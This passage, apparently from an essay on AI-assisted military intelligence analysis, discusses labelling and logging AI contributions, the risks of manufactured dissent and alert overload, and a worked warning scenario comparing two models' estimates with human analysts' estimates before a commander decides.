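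An analyst who believes a manager has slanted a judgment can complain in confidence to ODNI's analytic ombuds, normally after trying their own agency's procedures. This process protects analysts, but it was not designed to get a dissent to a commander within the hour.

In June 2026 a researcher at National Intelligence University, which educates US intelligence personnel, proposed going further. Analysts would label AI's contributions to a product and describe their prompts. Agencies would enforce requirements for dissent, devil's advocacy and structured techniques, use several models alongside human judgment, and train analysts in AI's limitations. They would also keep logs and review cases where AI-derived judgments led to mistakes. The logs and labels are the strongest part of the proposal, because without them nobody can trace an error to a model. The ACH trials are a reason to test structured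 techniques before requiring them.

Martin's September 2026 article describes intelligence as delegated sense-making. This suggests another reason for the labels, since a president who relies on that work ought to know if an analyst has passed part of it on to a model.

### False balance, ignored alarms and lost time

Software that always presents a rival view can create doubt where the evidence leaves little. If an AI assigned to play the skeptic writes a polished case for a bluff every time a brigade moves, readers may come to see every question as evenly balanced. The display should therefore show only disagreements between channels that reached their conclusions separately, with a probability for each view. Arguments written on assignment can stay in the analysts' workspace, labeled as such.

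More disagreement also means more alarms. Three good, independent channels split on nearly half of yes-or-no questions, so a headquarters with 200 such questions a day would have about 96 splits. If only five of those questions involve irreversible actions, and the software interrupts the commander only for splits on those five, it will do so two or three times a day. Somebody has to decide which questions qualify, and if they wrongly leave one out, the commander might not be alerted to an important split.

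The most serious objection to keeping assessments separate is that slower answers can get people killed. Channels that work in parallel take only as long as the slowest one, so three that need 5, 15 and 20 minutes finish in 20 minutes, not 40. The commander can take precautions while waiting. When a missile seems to be a minute away, as it did to the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003, there is no time for separate judgments, so people have to argue about the classification rules and safe flight corridors beforehand. Some delays will still kill people, but mistaken strikes do too, so the length of the wait should depend on how much harm each would do.

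### One warning question from start to finish

At one in the morning, twelve launchers leave their garrison. The three channels must judge whether the brigade will fire missiles within 48 hours. Because the question has a deadline, staff can score the answers later.

| Channel | What it sees at first | What it does not see until 1:20 |
|---|---|---|
| Fusion model | All reports and sensor data, with source numbers | The other channels' estimates |
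| Second model, chosen because it failed on different past questions | Original photographs and intercept transcripts | The fusion model's labels and summaries |
| Two human analysts | Original intercepts and agents' reports; a telephone line to the embassy | Any AI estimate or summary |

At 1:00 the software reports the movement to everyone without interpreting it. The commander orders his troops to take cover, which makes sense whether or not an attack is coming.

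By 1:20 each channel has recorded a probability for attack, exercise, bluff and "something else," along with the main reason for its estimate and what would change it. The fusion model puts the probability of an attack at 70 percent and the second model puts it at 55. The human analysts put it at 25 percent and favor an exercise, because they recognize the call signs.

The channels then exchange evidence. The fusion model has connected the mechanic's complaint with the count of twelve launchers and found that two must be decoys, which the analysts had missed. The analysts have learned from the embassy that the foreign government has invited journalists to the area, information that neither model had. Both facts make a bluff more likely.

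At 1:35 the system records revised estimates from each channel and keeps the old ones. The chance of an attack is now 45 percent according to the fusion model and 40 percent according to the second model. The analysts still estimate 25 percent, but they now favor a bluff over an exercise as the explanation. At 1:40 the map shows all three figures beside the brigade's symbol, with the invitation to journalists listed as the main reason for doubt. The analysts also telephone the duty officer.

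The commander keeps his troops under cover, delays a strike on the launchers and orders closer photographs to find out which launchers are real. If the photographs show a crew preparing to fire, he will act without waiting for another round of estimates.

This design needs about ten people to keep the two human seats filled, and it took 40 minutes. If the foreign government planned the decoys and the invitation to hide a real attack, sharing the evidence may also have moved all three channels in the wrong direction. After 48 hours, staff should score the 1:20 estimates separately from the 1:35 estimates to learn whether the channels err independently and whether the exchange made them more accurate.
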